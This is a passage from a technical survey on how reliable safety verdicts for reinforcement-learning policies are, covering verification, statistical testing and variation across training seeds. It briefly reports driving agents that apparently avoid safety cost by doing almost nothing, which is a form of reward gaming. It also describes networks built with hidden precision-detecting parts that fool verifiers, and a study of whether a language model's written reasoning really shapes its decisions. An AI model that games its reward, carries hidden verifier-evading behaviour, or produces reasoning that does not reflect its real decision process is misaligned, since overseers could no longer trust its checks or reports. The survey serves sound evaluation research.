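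Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's claims. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on the commercial solver Gurobi, to check whether any small change to an image would change how an image classifier classified it.

They first dimmed an image until the verifier only just declared it safe, so that lowering the brightness by less than one ten-millionth more would change the verdict. They then found a permitted change that brought the network as close as possible to a different answer, and added tiny random changes until rounding errors made it give that answer. The network therefore misclassified images that the verifier had ruled out. The rounding errors differed between implementations of the same network on ordinary processors and graphics processors, so each implementation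 needed its own search.

Bacci and Parker also use Gurobi and don't discuss rounding, but accidental rounding errors probably have little effect on their bounds. Jia and Rinard allowed for errors of about three millionths in the verifier's scores, and an error of that size changes a softmax probability by only about a millionth. That is far too small to explain a difference between 0.031 and 0.62. A yes-or-no verdict is more sensitive to rounding if the policy passes by a tiny margin, because a very small error can then change which action has the highest score.

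The constant M in the MILP constraints is another source of error. It must be at least as large as any value a neuron can take. Bacci notes that users can derive M from the range of reachable values or find it empirically. If an empirically chosen M is too small, the constraints exclude states that the agent can reach, and the calculated maximum may be below the true one.

Rounding errors can be much more serious when somebody exploits them deliberately. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden parts that detect the precision or order of the calculations. Such a network behaves well under exact arithmetic but differently on the targeted computer. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly. They point out that verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network doesn't run in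 exact arithmetic.

Training is unlikely to produce such a mechanism by accident, so it matters more to someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier than to a researcher comparing seeds. Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting parameters is not enough and that verifiers must account for rounding in both the network and their own calculations. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). A counterexample is easier to check, because an engineer can run the real network on that input and see whether it fails.

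### When the model comes from recorded behaviour

Bacci and Parker's groups cover every state the agent could reach. If engineers don't have a formula for the environment, they may instead build a graph from recorded episodes, but the graph contains only what occurred in those episodes. If a rare failure never occurred in them, a model checker can correctly calculate a failure probability of zero for a graph that lacks the dangerous states.

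*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes searching for counterexamples after an agent passes the check. The method groups recorded states into clusters and estimates the transition probabilities between them from the data. A separate neural network, the risk critic, predicts the future safety cost of each action, and clusters with a high predicted cost count as unsafe. Storm then calculates whether the probability of the agent reaching its goal without entering an unsafe cluster is at least the required value.

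If Storm finds no violation, the search starts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk and runs the policy from there. It measures how unfamiliar a state is by how much five additional networks, trained on the recorded data, disagree. When a state is too familiar, the search changes it in a direction where the policy's value estimates are inconsistent, which often means that training covered that area poorly. The search records a violation when the risk critic's prediction exceeds a threshold.

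Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient. They ran the search even where Storm had already found violations. Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2.

The search starts from risky states and alters them, possibly into states that the agent would never reach, so these counts don't mean that the policies fail in about 90% of ordinary episodes. Each recorded violation is also a prediction by the risk critic, not an observed collision. An engineer would have to replay each case from a normal starting state to find out whether the policy reaches the altered state and fails.

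The choice of clustering method also changed the verdicts. When Le and colleagues replaced their method with k-means, a standard way to group similar data points, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. An engineer who used k-means would have passed the Maze and insulin policies, although the graphs built with the original method contained violations for both. One reason may be that k-means clusters represented the policy's actions less accurately. In Navigation2, k-means preserved the policy's action in 60% of clusters, compared with 83% for the original method. For insulin dosing, the original method preserved it in only 37%, so a violation in that graph may not be real.

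A shield hands control to a more cautious policy when the risk critic predicts danger. With the shield added, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Storm's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the critic that triggers the shield also decides which clusters count as unsafe. If the critic underestimates a danger, the shield doesn't activate and the graph doesn't show it. The search relies on the same critic and could miss that danger too.

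Le and colleagues state a guarantee that their combined method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. The guarantee assumes that every unsafe path either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster marked as high-risk, that the critic's error is below a known limit everywhere, and that the five networks detect unfamiliar situations with probability at least 1 − δ. The first assumption rules out most of the blind spots that make the search necessary, and a finite set of recorded episodes can't prove it.

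## Testing one policy by simulation

Statistical model checking estimates q(θ), a fixed policy's violation probability, by running the policy many times and calculating the share of episodes that break the property. The estimate comes with a stated error, and the method doesn't require a formula for the environment. Unlike the Markov chain that Dong and colleagues estimated from trajectories, it doesn't simplify the robot's surroundings to a few risk levels. It also doesn't have to store the states, so it works for models far too large for exact calculation. However, the estimate depends on which episodes happen to occur in the test.

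### How many episodes an estimate needs

If x of n independent episodes break the property, the estimate is q̂ = x/n. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr[|q̂ − q(θ)| ≥ ε] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the test needs 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 episodes. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the error at 0.01 adds far fewer episodes, for a total of 26,492.

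The formula works for every possible q(θ), including the case where results vary most, when half of all episodes fail. It therefore gives a higher number of episodes than necessary for policies that rarely fail. If q(θ) is near 0.045, about 1,650 episodes give roughly the same error and confidence, but the tester doesn't know q(θ) in advance.

An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the observed number of failures, x. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is the value of q at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the value at which x or more failures would have that probability. For 45 failures in 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from 0.033 to 0.060. If no episode fails and only an upper limit matters, the limit is the solution to (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. A thousand episodes without a failure therefore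 support the claim that q(θ) is at most 0.003, but not that it is zero.

The 95% means that if many testers repeat the whole procedure, at least 95% of their intervals should contain q(θ). Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, call a statistical method sound if this holds for every value of q(θ). This is weaker than soundness in a proof tool, because an interval from a sound method can still miss the true value. They warn that the most widely used intervals, which assume normally distributed errors, meet the 95% requirement only on average over all values of q(θ).

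The error can be large for safe policies. In the earlier example with q(θ) = 0.006, about 55% of the 100-episode tests have no failures, and the normal interval then shrinks to the single point 0. So at most 45% of these nominal 95% intervals contain q(θ).

### A limit close to the true value

Suppose a policy has a true violation probability of 0.045 and the limit is 0.05, so the policy counts as safe. A tester runs 1,000 episodes and rejects the policy if more than 50 fail. On average 45 fail, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.045 × 0.955) = 6.6. The probability that the tester rejects this safe policy is therefore about 0.20.

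One tester in five rejects this policy, so two independent testers disagree about it 32% of the time, even though it hasn't been retrained between tests. The opposite mistake is also common, since a policy with a true value of 0.055 passes about 27% of tests.

With 10,000 episodes, the chance of rejecting the first policy falls to less than 1%. But if its true violation probability were 0.049, the same test would reject it 31% of the time. No fixed number of episodes gives stable verdicts for every policy, because a policy's violation probability can be arbitrarily close to the limit.

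A more careful rule passes the policy if the whole confidence interval is below the limit, fails it if the whole interval is above the limit, and otherwise leaves it undecided. With a one-sided 95% confidence bound, a policy passes if it fails in at most 38 of 1,000 episodes. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 0.05 then passes less than 5% of the time, but the safe policy, with a rate of 0.045, passes only 16% of the time. The safe policy would need roughly 15,600 episodes for a 90% chance of passing.

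A sequential test can save episodes by checking after each one whether there is enough evidence to stop. The best-known version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares two failure probabilities on either side of the limit, such as 0.045 and 0.055. Each failure adds ln(0.055/0.045) = 0.2007 to a running score, and each safe episode subtracts ln(0.955/0.945) = 0.0105. The test stops when the score reaches either boundary, passing the policy at −2.94 and rejecting it at +2.94. These boundaries, ±ln(0.95/0.05), keep the chance of a wrong verdict at about 5% for policies with a failure probability of 0.045 or 0.055, and lower for policies further from the limit.

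A policy that never fails passes the sequential test after 280 episodes. On average, the test takes about 350 episodes for a policy with a failure rate of 0.01 and 2,600 for one with a rate of 0.045. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 5,100 episodes whatever the policy's failure rate. At a failure rate of exactly 0.05, the sequential test takes about 4,100 episodes on average, and the policy is about equally likely to pass or fail.

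The tester has to choose the stopping rule beforehand. If the tester recomputes an ordinary confidence interval after every episode and stops as soon as it falls below the limit, the policy has many chances to pass by luck. Gros and colleagues point out that even the established Chow–Robbins method, which continues until the interval is narrow enough, can have much less than its stated confidence at any particular width.

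### A neural network on the Racetrack

A formal model such as an MDP doesn't specify which actions the agent takes, so a simulator can't run it without a way to choose them. In deep statistical model checking, which Gros and Hermanns (2020) introduced, the trained network chooses the actions. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network, receives an action and draws the next state from the model's probabilities. The simulator treats the network as a black box and never examines its weights. But Mazouni and colleagues note that the method still needs an executable formal model of the task.

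The main experiments use Racetrack, a simplified driving task on a grid in which a vehicle must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the vehicle can change its horizontal and vertical speed by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. With probability 0.2, the action fails and the vehicle keeps its old velocity, as on a slippery road.

The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. In training, the reward for reaching the goal was 100, and the penalty for a crash was between 20 and 50. Harsher penalties produced policies that tended to stand still or drive in circles. These policies would do well on a test that counted only crashes, so the experiments also estimated the probability of reaching the goal.

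The tests started the vehicle at rest in each cell of the map and estimated its chances to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. On the smallest of three maps, the crash probability of the best policy was mostly below 0.1. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the track. In a stress test on a larger map, actions failed with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. An exact model checker calculated the best result any policy could achieve under these conditions, and the network came close to it only near the goal line. The remaining failures were therefore partly due to the network and not just to the slippery road.

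The maps also showed problems that were not visible in the training scores. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average return rose slightly and the policy became better at reaching the goal overall, but in one area near the start its probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a policy that always started from the starting line in training happened to find the lower route first and kept using it, so it learned nothing about the upper part of the ring. Starting some training episodes at random places on the map fixes this.

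Policies of middling quality needed the most episodes to test. A few episodes gave a clear result for poor policies, which almost always crashed, and for good ones, which almost always reached the goal. The number of episodes per starting cell hardly increased as the map grew to almost 150 million states, although each episode took longer. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 processing hours.

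### Tools and further training

The MoGym tool lets users supply a formal model with a goal to reach and states to avoid, train an agent on it, and then test that agent by deep statistical model checking. The agent can be a neural network or any other program that returns an action for each state.

In trials, an agent learned a city driving task in about a minute and Racetrack in about 22 minutes. On two other tasks, involving elevators and a communication protocol, the agents sometimes reached the goal during training but failed to generalize. MoGym tested the driving policies after every 1,000 training episodes, and the average return again predicted the probability of reaching the goal poorly.

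If a model contains choices that the agent doesn't control, MoGym makes them uniformly at random and warns the user. Suppose another car can either wait or cut in, and cutting in causes a crash. MoGym would report a crash probability of 0.5, but if the other driver always cut in, the true value would be 1. The confidence interval doesn't account for the error this assumption can cause.

PyDSMC does the same kind of testing without a formal model, using any simulator that supports Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. Gros and colleagues compared training curves with separate test episodes in which the agent no longer explored and its weights stayed fixed. The training curve was mostly outside the confidence interval of the separate tests. The two also peaked at different times, so an engineer who kept the checkpoint with the best training score would have missed much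 better ones.

Test results can also be used to choose where an agent trains next. Training pauses for evaluation stages, which estimate the policy's chance of success from different starting states, and more training episodes then start from the states where it does badly. On Racetrack, this made performance more even across the map and raised the probability of reaching the goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, by Gros, Müller and colleagues, continues this work.

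### Testing many cases and keeping the best

A Racetrack map contains hundreds of separate estimates, each with 95% confidence. If each of 500 cells has a 5% chance of an error above 0.01, about 25 can be wrong, and a small dangerous patch on the map may be due to sampling error. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability among the cells. Each cell then gets δ = 0.05/500 = 0.0001, and the Hoeffding formula requires 49,518 episodes per cell instead of 18,445.

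Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated violation probability biases that estimate downward. Suppose an engineer tests ten policies for 200 episodes each, and all ten have a true violation probability of 0.05. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.028 on average. The chosen policy is no safer than the others, and its low estimate is due to chance. If it were tested on 200 new episodes, the expected estimate would be 0.05.

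In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) deal with both problems on a larger scale. They test thousands of randomly generated policies, which they call strategies, to find good trade-offs between several goals, such as using a satellite as much as possible without draining its battery.

Each strategy is a 32-bit number. When the simulation reaches a state with k possible actions, it hashes this number together with the state, divides the result by k, and uses the remainder to select the action. The same number always selects the same action in the same state, so a simulator can run any of about four billion strategies without storing a table of their actions.

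The algorithms discard unpromising strategies after a few episodes and test the rest more thoroughly. The final evaluation uses only new episodes, because the earlier ones favour strategies that were lucky in them. It also divides the permitted error among all the strategies and goals. The trade-offs it reports are therefore achievable with the stated confidence.

The study used 40 benchmark problems and sampled fewer than 10,000 strategies in each experiment. On a treasure-hunting task with 26 million states, the exact model checker didn't finish within an hour. Strategy sampling took less than half a minute, but its worst result was off by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1, depending on the settings. On a task that involved carrying breakable bottles, the factor was 43 to 117.

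A finite sample of strategies can't show how much better the untested ones are unless we know how likely the sampling is to find a good strategy. These strategies are also random rules, not trained agents, so the experiments don't show how much policies from different seeds would vary.

### Guarantees from scenario optimization

Scenario optimization uses random episodes to make a choice, such as where to draw the boundary between safe and unsafe states. It then gives an upper bound on the probability that a new episode will contradict that choice.

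In the simplest case, a tester runs 300 episodes and records how close the robot comes to an obstacle in each. Suppose the smallest distance is 12 cm. More than 1% of all possible episodes can come closer than the sample's minimum only if all 300 episodes missed the closest 1%, which has a probability of at most 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that at most 1% of new episodes will come closer than 12 cm. This works for any distribution of distances, as long as the episodes are independent.

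A boundary with more adjustable numbers can fit the sampled episodes more closely, which weakens the guarantee. For convex optimization problems with d adjustable numbers, the limit ε on the violation probability solves

Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n episodes, and β is the permitted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 300 episodes and β = 0.05, ε is 1% for d = 1 but about 5.2% for d = 10. The second value is also the exact binomial limit after 9 failures in 300 episodes. Each additional adjustable number costs as much as one more failure.

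*PAS* (Singh and Easwaran), short for "probably approximate safety", applies scenario optimization to reinforcement learning policies. "Approximate" means that the policy may still violate the property with a small probability ε. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β, which is below 1 because the sample may be unrepresentative. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses the same technique in robot control, where a neural network approximates the set of states from which a system could get into danger.

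*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) shows how such a guarantee can cover a region of states. The method uses barrier certificates, which are functions that are zero or positive in states it considers safe. It constructs two certificates from the same sampled trajectories. The one that tolerates a lower violation probability marks a smaller region as safe, and the method treats states between the two boundaries as tentatively unsafe. A generative network produces more of these states, and the agent then trains on them.

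The method labels whole trajectories as safe or unsafe instead of single states. It can therefore handle properties such as a limit on a car's average speed, which can't be checked at a single moment. The guarantee assumes that every permitted starting state is safe and that the sampled trajectories have the same distribution as those in actual use. It doesn't apply to the policy after the extra training, so the retrained policy needs its own certificate.

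### Failures too rare to sample

If a robot crashes on average once in a million episodes, a test of 100,000 episodes will show no crash about 90% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the crash probability is at most one in a million takes about three million episodes without a crash. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million episodes.

Scenario optimization has the same difficulty, because a boundary can't reflect a failure that never occurred in the sample. In *Statistical Verification of Neural Networks*, Webb (2018) describes ordinary yes-or-no verification as the special case of asking whether the violation probability is exactly zero. Plain sampling can show that the probability isn't zero by finding one failure, but it can never confirm that it is zero.

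One remedy, importance splitting, divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Before the robot hits an obstacle, it must come within 50 cm, then within 40, 30, 20 and 10 cm. If each of these five steps and the final contact has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has occurred, the crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

The tester simulates 5,400 episodes and saves the robot's state the first time it comes within 50 cm, which happens in about 540 episodes. The next 5,400 simulations start from these saved states and continue until the robot either comes within 40 cm or finishes its episode. After six such stages, the tester estimates the crash probability by multiplying together the share of simulations in each stage that reached that stage's distance.

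Each share has a relative standard error of √(0.9 / (0.1 × 5,400)) = 4.1%, so the product of all six has a relative standard error of about √6 × 4.1% = 10%. The whole test takes 32,400 partial episodes instead of 100 million full ones.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats all the saved states of a stage as equally dangerous. If most crashes come from the few robots that arrive at high speed, the error is larger, and a small sample may contain none of them. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, and failures that give some warning, so it wouldn't help with a motor that suddenly jams at full power.

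### The spread of one agent's scores

In 2019, researchers commonly summarized a trained agent's performance with a single average score. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) studied the variation that such averages hide. They trained agents for five Atari games, using three algorithms with ten seeds each, then had every agent play 100 games.

In Breakout, agents trained with a version of PPO had an average score of 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. Their scores covered almost the whole range possible in the game's first level. The standard error can be small even when scores vary this much, because it only measures how precisely the test estimated the average.

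In Q*bert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm averaged a score of 2,425.4. Agents tended to score either low or high, so scores near the average were among the rarest. The other two algorithms didn't produce this pattern, so the game is probably not the cause. Researchers often make games less predictable by randomly repeating the agents' actions, but these games didn't include that, so much of the spread probably came from the agents' own random choices.

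An average safety cost can hide a pattern like the one in Q*bert, as with the earlier robot that rarely touches a wall but scrapes along it for 50 steps when it does. This can't happen with a violation probability, because each episode either breaks the property or doesn't.

For some games, all ten seeds had similar distributions of scores. Clary and colleagues point out that a tester who ran only a few episodes per agent could have mistaken the random spread of each agent's scores for a difference between seeds. The same can happen in safety testing. If ten policies all have a violation probability of 0.05 and each runs for 20 episodes, about four will have no violations, about four will have one, and the rest will have two or more.

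Longer tests remove these false differences but not the real ones. For the policy θ₁ from the earlier example, with q(θ₁) = 0.006, the standard error is 0.0024 after 1,000 episodes and 0.00024 after 100,000. Neither test provides information about θ₂, the other policy that the same training method can produce, so to judge the method, a tester has to use part of the budget for more training runs.

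## Measured safety when training is repeated

Early work on repeated training measured performance, not safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to make a simulated robot called HalfCheetah run, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the scores in each group. The averages differed enough that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, as if the two groups had used different methods.

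Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and many of these splits would probably give a smaller difference. But the result shows that even an average over five runs can mislead. Henderson and colleagues also point out that some papers report only the best few of their runs. In a safety study, this would leave out the worst runs, which matter most.

### When the same seed gives the same policy

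Retraining with a different seed shows what else the training method can produce, whereas reusing the same seed tests whether the software can reproduce a run exactly.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. They did five runs with the same seed and five with different seeds, each for 500,000 steps. They compared the policies using hashes, short codes calculated from all of a network's weights.

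With the same seed, the hashes of all five runs matched at every checkpoint, and the final return was always 18.43. With different seeds, no checkpoints matched, and the final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27.

A safety check that uses no random numbers would give the same result for all five same-seed policies. But five copies of a policy provide no more information about the training method than one, so reporting "18.43 ± 0.00 over five runs" would give a false impression of precision. Reproducible training helps in practice because an engineer who finds a dangerous policy can repeat the run and look for the point where the failure first appeared.

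The hover task had no safety cost, and all the runs used the same hardware. Nagarajan and colleagues' deterministic program gave different learning curves on two machines, so repeating the hover task on a different computer might also give different results. Haridevan and colleagues claim exact repetition only for readings of the drone's state, not for camera images.

### Same-seed runs that diverged

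Reruns were much less consistent in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*. Most of its agents learned with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward. The weight rises while the average cost per episode is above a budget, set at 25, and falls when it is below.

In one task, FormulaOne, a simulated race car must follow a walled track with barriers. Each collision adds 1 to the cost, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Across five pairs of runs with identical settings, returns within a pair differed by up to 47%. In four of the pairs, one run's cost was more than twice the other's in at least one epoch, a training period of 20,000 steps. A brief spike during training can produce such a gap, so the final costs may have been closer.

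A second comparison includes the final costs. The researchers trained agents with five seeds, then repeated all five runs with the same seeds and settings. These agents also received a small bonus based on CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text description, such as one of safe driving. The table shows the average cost per episode during training.

| Seed | Final epoch, first set | Final epoch, second set | Last ten epochs, first set | Last ten epochs, second set |
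|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 21.7 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 23.1 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Runs within budget | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At the final epoch, seed 789 passes in the first set and fails in the second. The second set has a lower average cost at that epoch than the first (20.1 against 22.4) but fewer runs within budget. Over the last ten epochs, seed 456 has the highest cost in the first set and the lowest in the second. Four of the ten runs pass over one of these periods and fail over the other, so the result also depends on the period chosen.

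Some of these reversals may be due to sampling error. The final-epoch figure is an average over the last 100 episodes, so a few bad episodes can dominate it. If 6 of the 100 episodes have a cost of 350 each and the rest have a cost of zero, the average is 21. Two more bad episodes raise it to 28, above the budget. Sampling error is a harder explanation to apply to seed 456, because the difference is large and covers more episodes.

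A low cost in this task also doesn't mean that the car drives well. In tests of 20 policies from six methods, no car completed the first of the route's seven stages, and the methods whose cars drove furthest had the highest costs. So although the reruns show that repeating training with the same seed can change whether a policy stays within the cost budget, they don't show that one run produced a safer driver than another.

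### Randomness that the seed doesn't control

Robot simulators often run separately from the learning program and exchange messages with it through software called middleware. If the simulator doesn't wait for the policy's next action, the robot keeps moving while the message is on its way. When the policy detects a wall and sends a command to turn, the command might arrive after two simulation steps in one run and after five in the next because the computer is busy. The robot then turns in a different place, so the policy gets different experience from that point on and learns different behavior.

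Haridevan and colleagues compared ROS 2, a common robotics middleware, with their own software over 100 trials from identical starting states. With ROS 2, the delay varied and the robot's paths drifted apart. With their software, the paths were effectively identical. It runs the policy and the simulator in a single process, where the simulator applies an action, advances a fixed number of steps, and stops until it receives the next action.

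Parallel execution can cause similar differences. Many learning programs collect experience from several copies of the simulator at once. To save time, they may start processing as soon as the first few copies finish a step. Which copies finish first can depend on processor timing, so the data may arrive in a different order when the run is repeated.

Hardware is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the differences between the FormulaOne reruns. The runs used a shared cluster with several models of graphics processor, so a rerun may have used a different one. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that tiny arithmetic differences in a graphics processor are enough to make training runs diverge.

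The simulator can also ignore the seed or carry information over from earlier episodes. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* describes both problems in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. MetaDrive can draw new traffic at every reset, even if the seed for the road layout stays the same. If it stays open between episodes, it also keeps some of its internal state, which can affect later results. For their final tests, the researchers fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for every episode, after which five repeated episodes gave identical returns, costs and lengths. They kept the random traffic during training so that the agents would experience more varied situations.

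Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator in the study, doesn't reproduce the same starting position from the same seed. Two policies tested with the same seeds therefore start from different positions, and some of the difference in their costs may come from how easy or hard those positions are.

### Does the safer method stay the same?

The largest set of repeated runs in the study comes from MetaDrive's Hard setting, which has dense traffic and a large map. The researchers trained ten policies with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian and ten with the CLIP bonus. They tested each policy for 50 episodes and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. The table gives the percentage of episodes that were catastrophes.

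| Seed | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 26 | 24 |
| 123 | 22 | 10 |
| 456 | 60 | 18 |
| 789 | 14 | 40 |
| 1337 | 34 | 12 |
| 2024 | 44 | 24 |
| 2718 | 24 | 20 |
| 3141 | 26 | 20 |
| 4242 | 34 | 20 |
| 5555 | 32 | 6 |
| Average | 31.6 | 19.4 |

A catastrophe rate of about 30%, estimated from 50 episodes, has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The PPO-Lagrangian results have a standard deviation of 12.2 points across seeds, so sampling error explains only part of the spread. The policies' true catastrophe rates probably have a standard deviation of around 10 points.

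The CLIP bonus gave a lower rate with nine of the ten seeds, but a researcher who had used only seed 789 would have concluded that it nearly tripled the rate. Pairing runs by seed is somewhat arbitrary, because two methods that share a seed soon train on different data. Among all 100 possible pairs of one run from each method, the CLIP policy has the lower rate in 82 and the higher rate in 16, and two are ties. So a researcher who trained each method once would get the opposite ranking about one time in six.

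On the Medium setting, with five seeds per method, the CLIP bonus gave fewer catastrophes with three of them but a slightly higher average, 28.0% against 26.0%. The same calculation gives 12 pairs in favour of each method and one tie, so it favours neither.

The researchers also trained a second set of CLIP agents to test a calibration step, but the step was not active in MetaDrive, so the second set repeats the first with the same settings. Its catastrophe rate was 27.6% on Hard and 21.2% on Medium, compared with 19.4% and 28.0% in the first set. If the study had used only the second set, the advantage of the CLIP bonus on Hard would have been 4.0 points instead of 12.2, and its 2.0-point disadvantage on Medium would have been a 4.8-point advantage. Differences of this size between two sets of five to ten runs can easily arise by chance.

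According to the study, the improvement on Hard is detectable but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points. Better driving may not explain all of it. In 28.6% of the CLIP agents' episodes, the car had no cost but earned almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Most of these episodes came from two seeds, so a few runs may have learned to avoid danger by doing very little.

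### Does the pass verdict stay the same?

Only one of these 36 MetaDrive policies, a PPO-Lagrangian policy on Medium, stayed within the average cost budget of 25 in the tests. Its average cost was 17. The four other seeds of the same method had average costs between 193 and 255, more than seven times the budget.

FormulaOne shows a similar pattern. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is another algorithm designed to keep costs within a budget. On the track with fewer barriers near the route, its final training costs for three seeds were 28, 54 and 24, while PPO-Lagrangian's were 24, 43 and 137. PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost with two of the three seeds, but its average was almost twice as high. It met the budget only with the first seed, and CPO did so only with the third.

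On the harder track, each of the two algorithms again passed with one seed out of three. FOCOPS, CUP and P3O, three other algorithms for learning under a cost limit, did the same. All five had average costs above the budget, but a researcher who trained any one of them only once could have reported that it satisfied its constraint.

Retraining doesn't always have such large effects. In a Bullet Safety-Gym task where a car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the researchers tested twelve policies for 200 episodes each. Catastrophe rates ranged from 8.5% to 16%, roughly the spread that sampling error alone would produce. Average costs ranged from 26.0 to 42.5, all above the budget, so all twelve policies failed. The policy with the lowest cost was close enough to the budget that it might have passed if tested again.

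### A language model's reasoning

Language models can also learn by reinforcement learning, and repeating the training can change properties that matter for supervising them. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. People can use such reasoning to check why a system acts as it does, for example why a medical assistant did not raise a concern, but only if the reasoning influences the decision.

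To measure this influence, one test kept only the first half of the model's reasoning, and another replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. Before the additional training, the model changed its decision in 27.7% of cases with half the reasoning and in 40.3% with the neutral text. The difference, 0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that the content of the reasoning helps to determine the decision, because half of the reasoning preserves more decisions than the neutral text does.

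The neutral text is needed because disrupting the reasoning in any way tends to make this model speak. Without it, Mendi and Bent could have mistaken this tendency for evidence that the model relied on what it had written.

The model was then trained with two reward formulas, using three seeds for each. The first rewarded only correct decisions. The second added a bonus if cutting the reasoning short changed the decision, to make the model rely more on its reasoning.

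| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| With a bonus for relying on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the first reward, the gap was positive for two seeds and negative for one. Each result was statistically significant on its own, but each test covered only one trained model. A researcher who trained only one model could have concluded that its reasoning supported its decisions or that it did not, depending on the seed.

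The average gap was higher with the bonus (0.084) than with the first reward (0.029). But the first reward's results ranged over 0.18, more than three times the difference between the averages. In the nine pairings of one run from each reward, the bonus looked worse in two and equal in one. Mendi and Bent conclude that the experiment doesn't show a difference between the rewards, and that such comparisons should treat each training run as one observation, however many test examples it includes.

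Random sampling during training may contribute to the variation between runs. For each conversation, the training algorithm samples eight answers and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. With the first reward, if all eight lead to the same decision, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that conversation. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66. One run may therefore happen to sample a correct answer and learn from it, while another doesn't. Mendi and Bent use this mechanism to explain why training did not improve the model's decisions, but they don't apply it to the differences between runs.

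The dependence gap does not measure harm, because a model whose reasoning strongly influences its actions can still reason its way to a harmful one. A low or negative gap is a problem for oversight because people who read the reasoning may approve a decision that has other causes.

Another experiment measured the model's errors more directly. Before the additional training, the model stayed silent in 57.9% of the cases where it should have spoken. Training with an extra penalty for this mistake reduced that share to 15.8%, but increased the share of cases where the model spoke when it should have stayed silent from 23.2% to 79%. Because this was a single run, it doesn't show how often the same penalty would have this effect. Mendi and Bent present it only as proof that such a change is possible while the model continues to write out its reasoning.

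### How often researchers report variation between runs

Of the 66 cybersecurity papers reviewed in *SoK*, 38 did not discuss repeated training runs and 22 analysed them. Two reviewers rated each paper independently and discussed any disagreements. When the evidence was unclear, they chose the more favourable rating, so the true number of papers with this problem may be higher. The papers came from highly ranked venues or had many citations, so the problem also affects prominent work.

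The review also found that 28 of the 66 papers did not show that training had settled into a stable policy. Their results may therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on the seed, which makes the problem of single runs worse. Another 21 papers reported none of their training settings, so other researchers would have difficulty repeating the runs.

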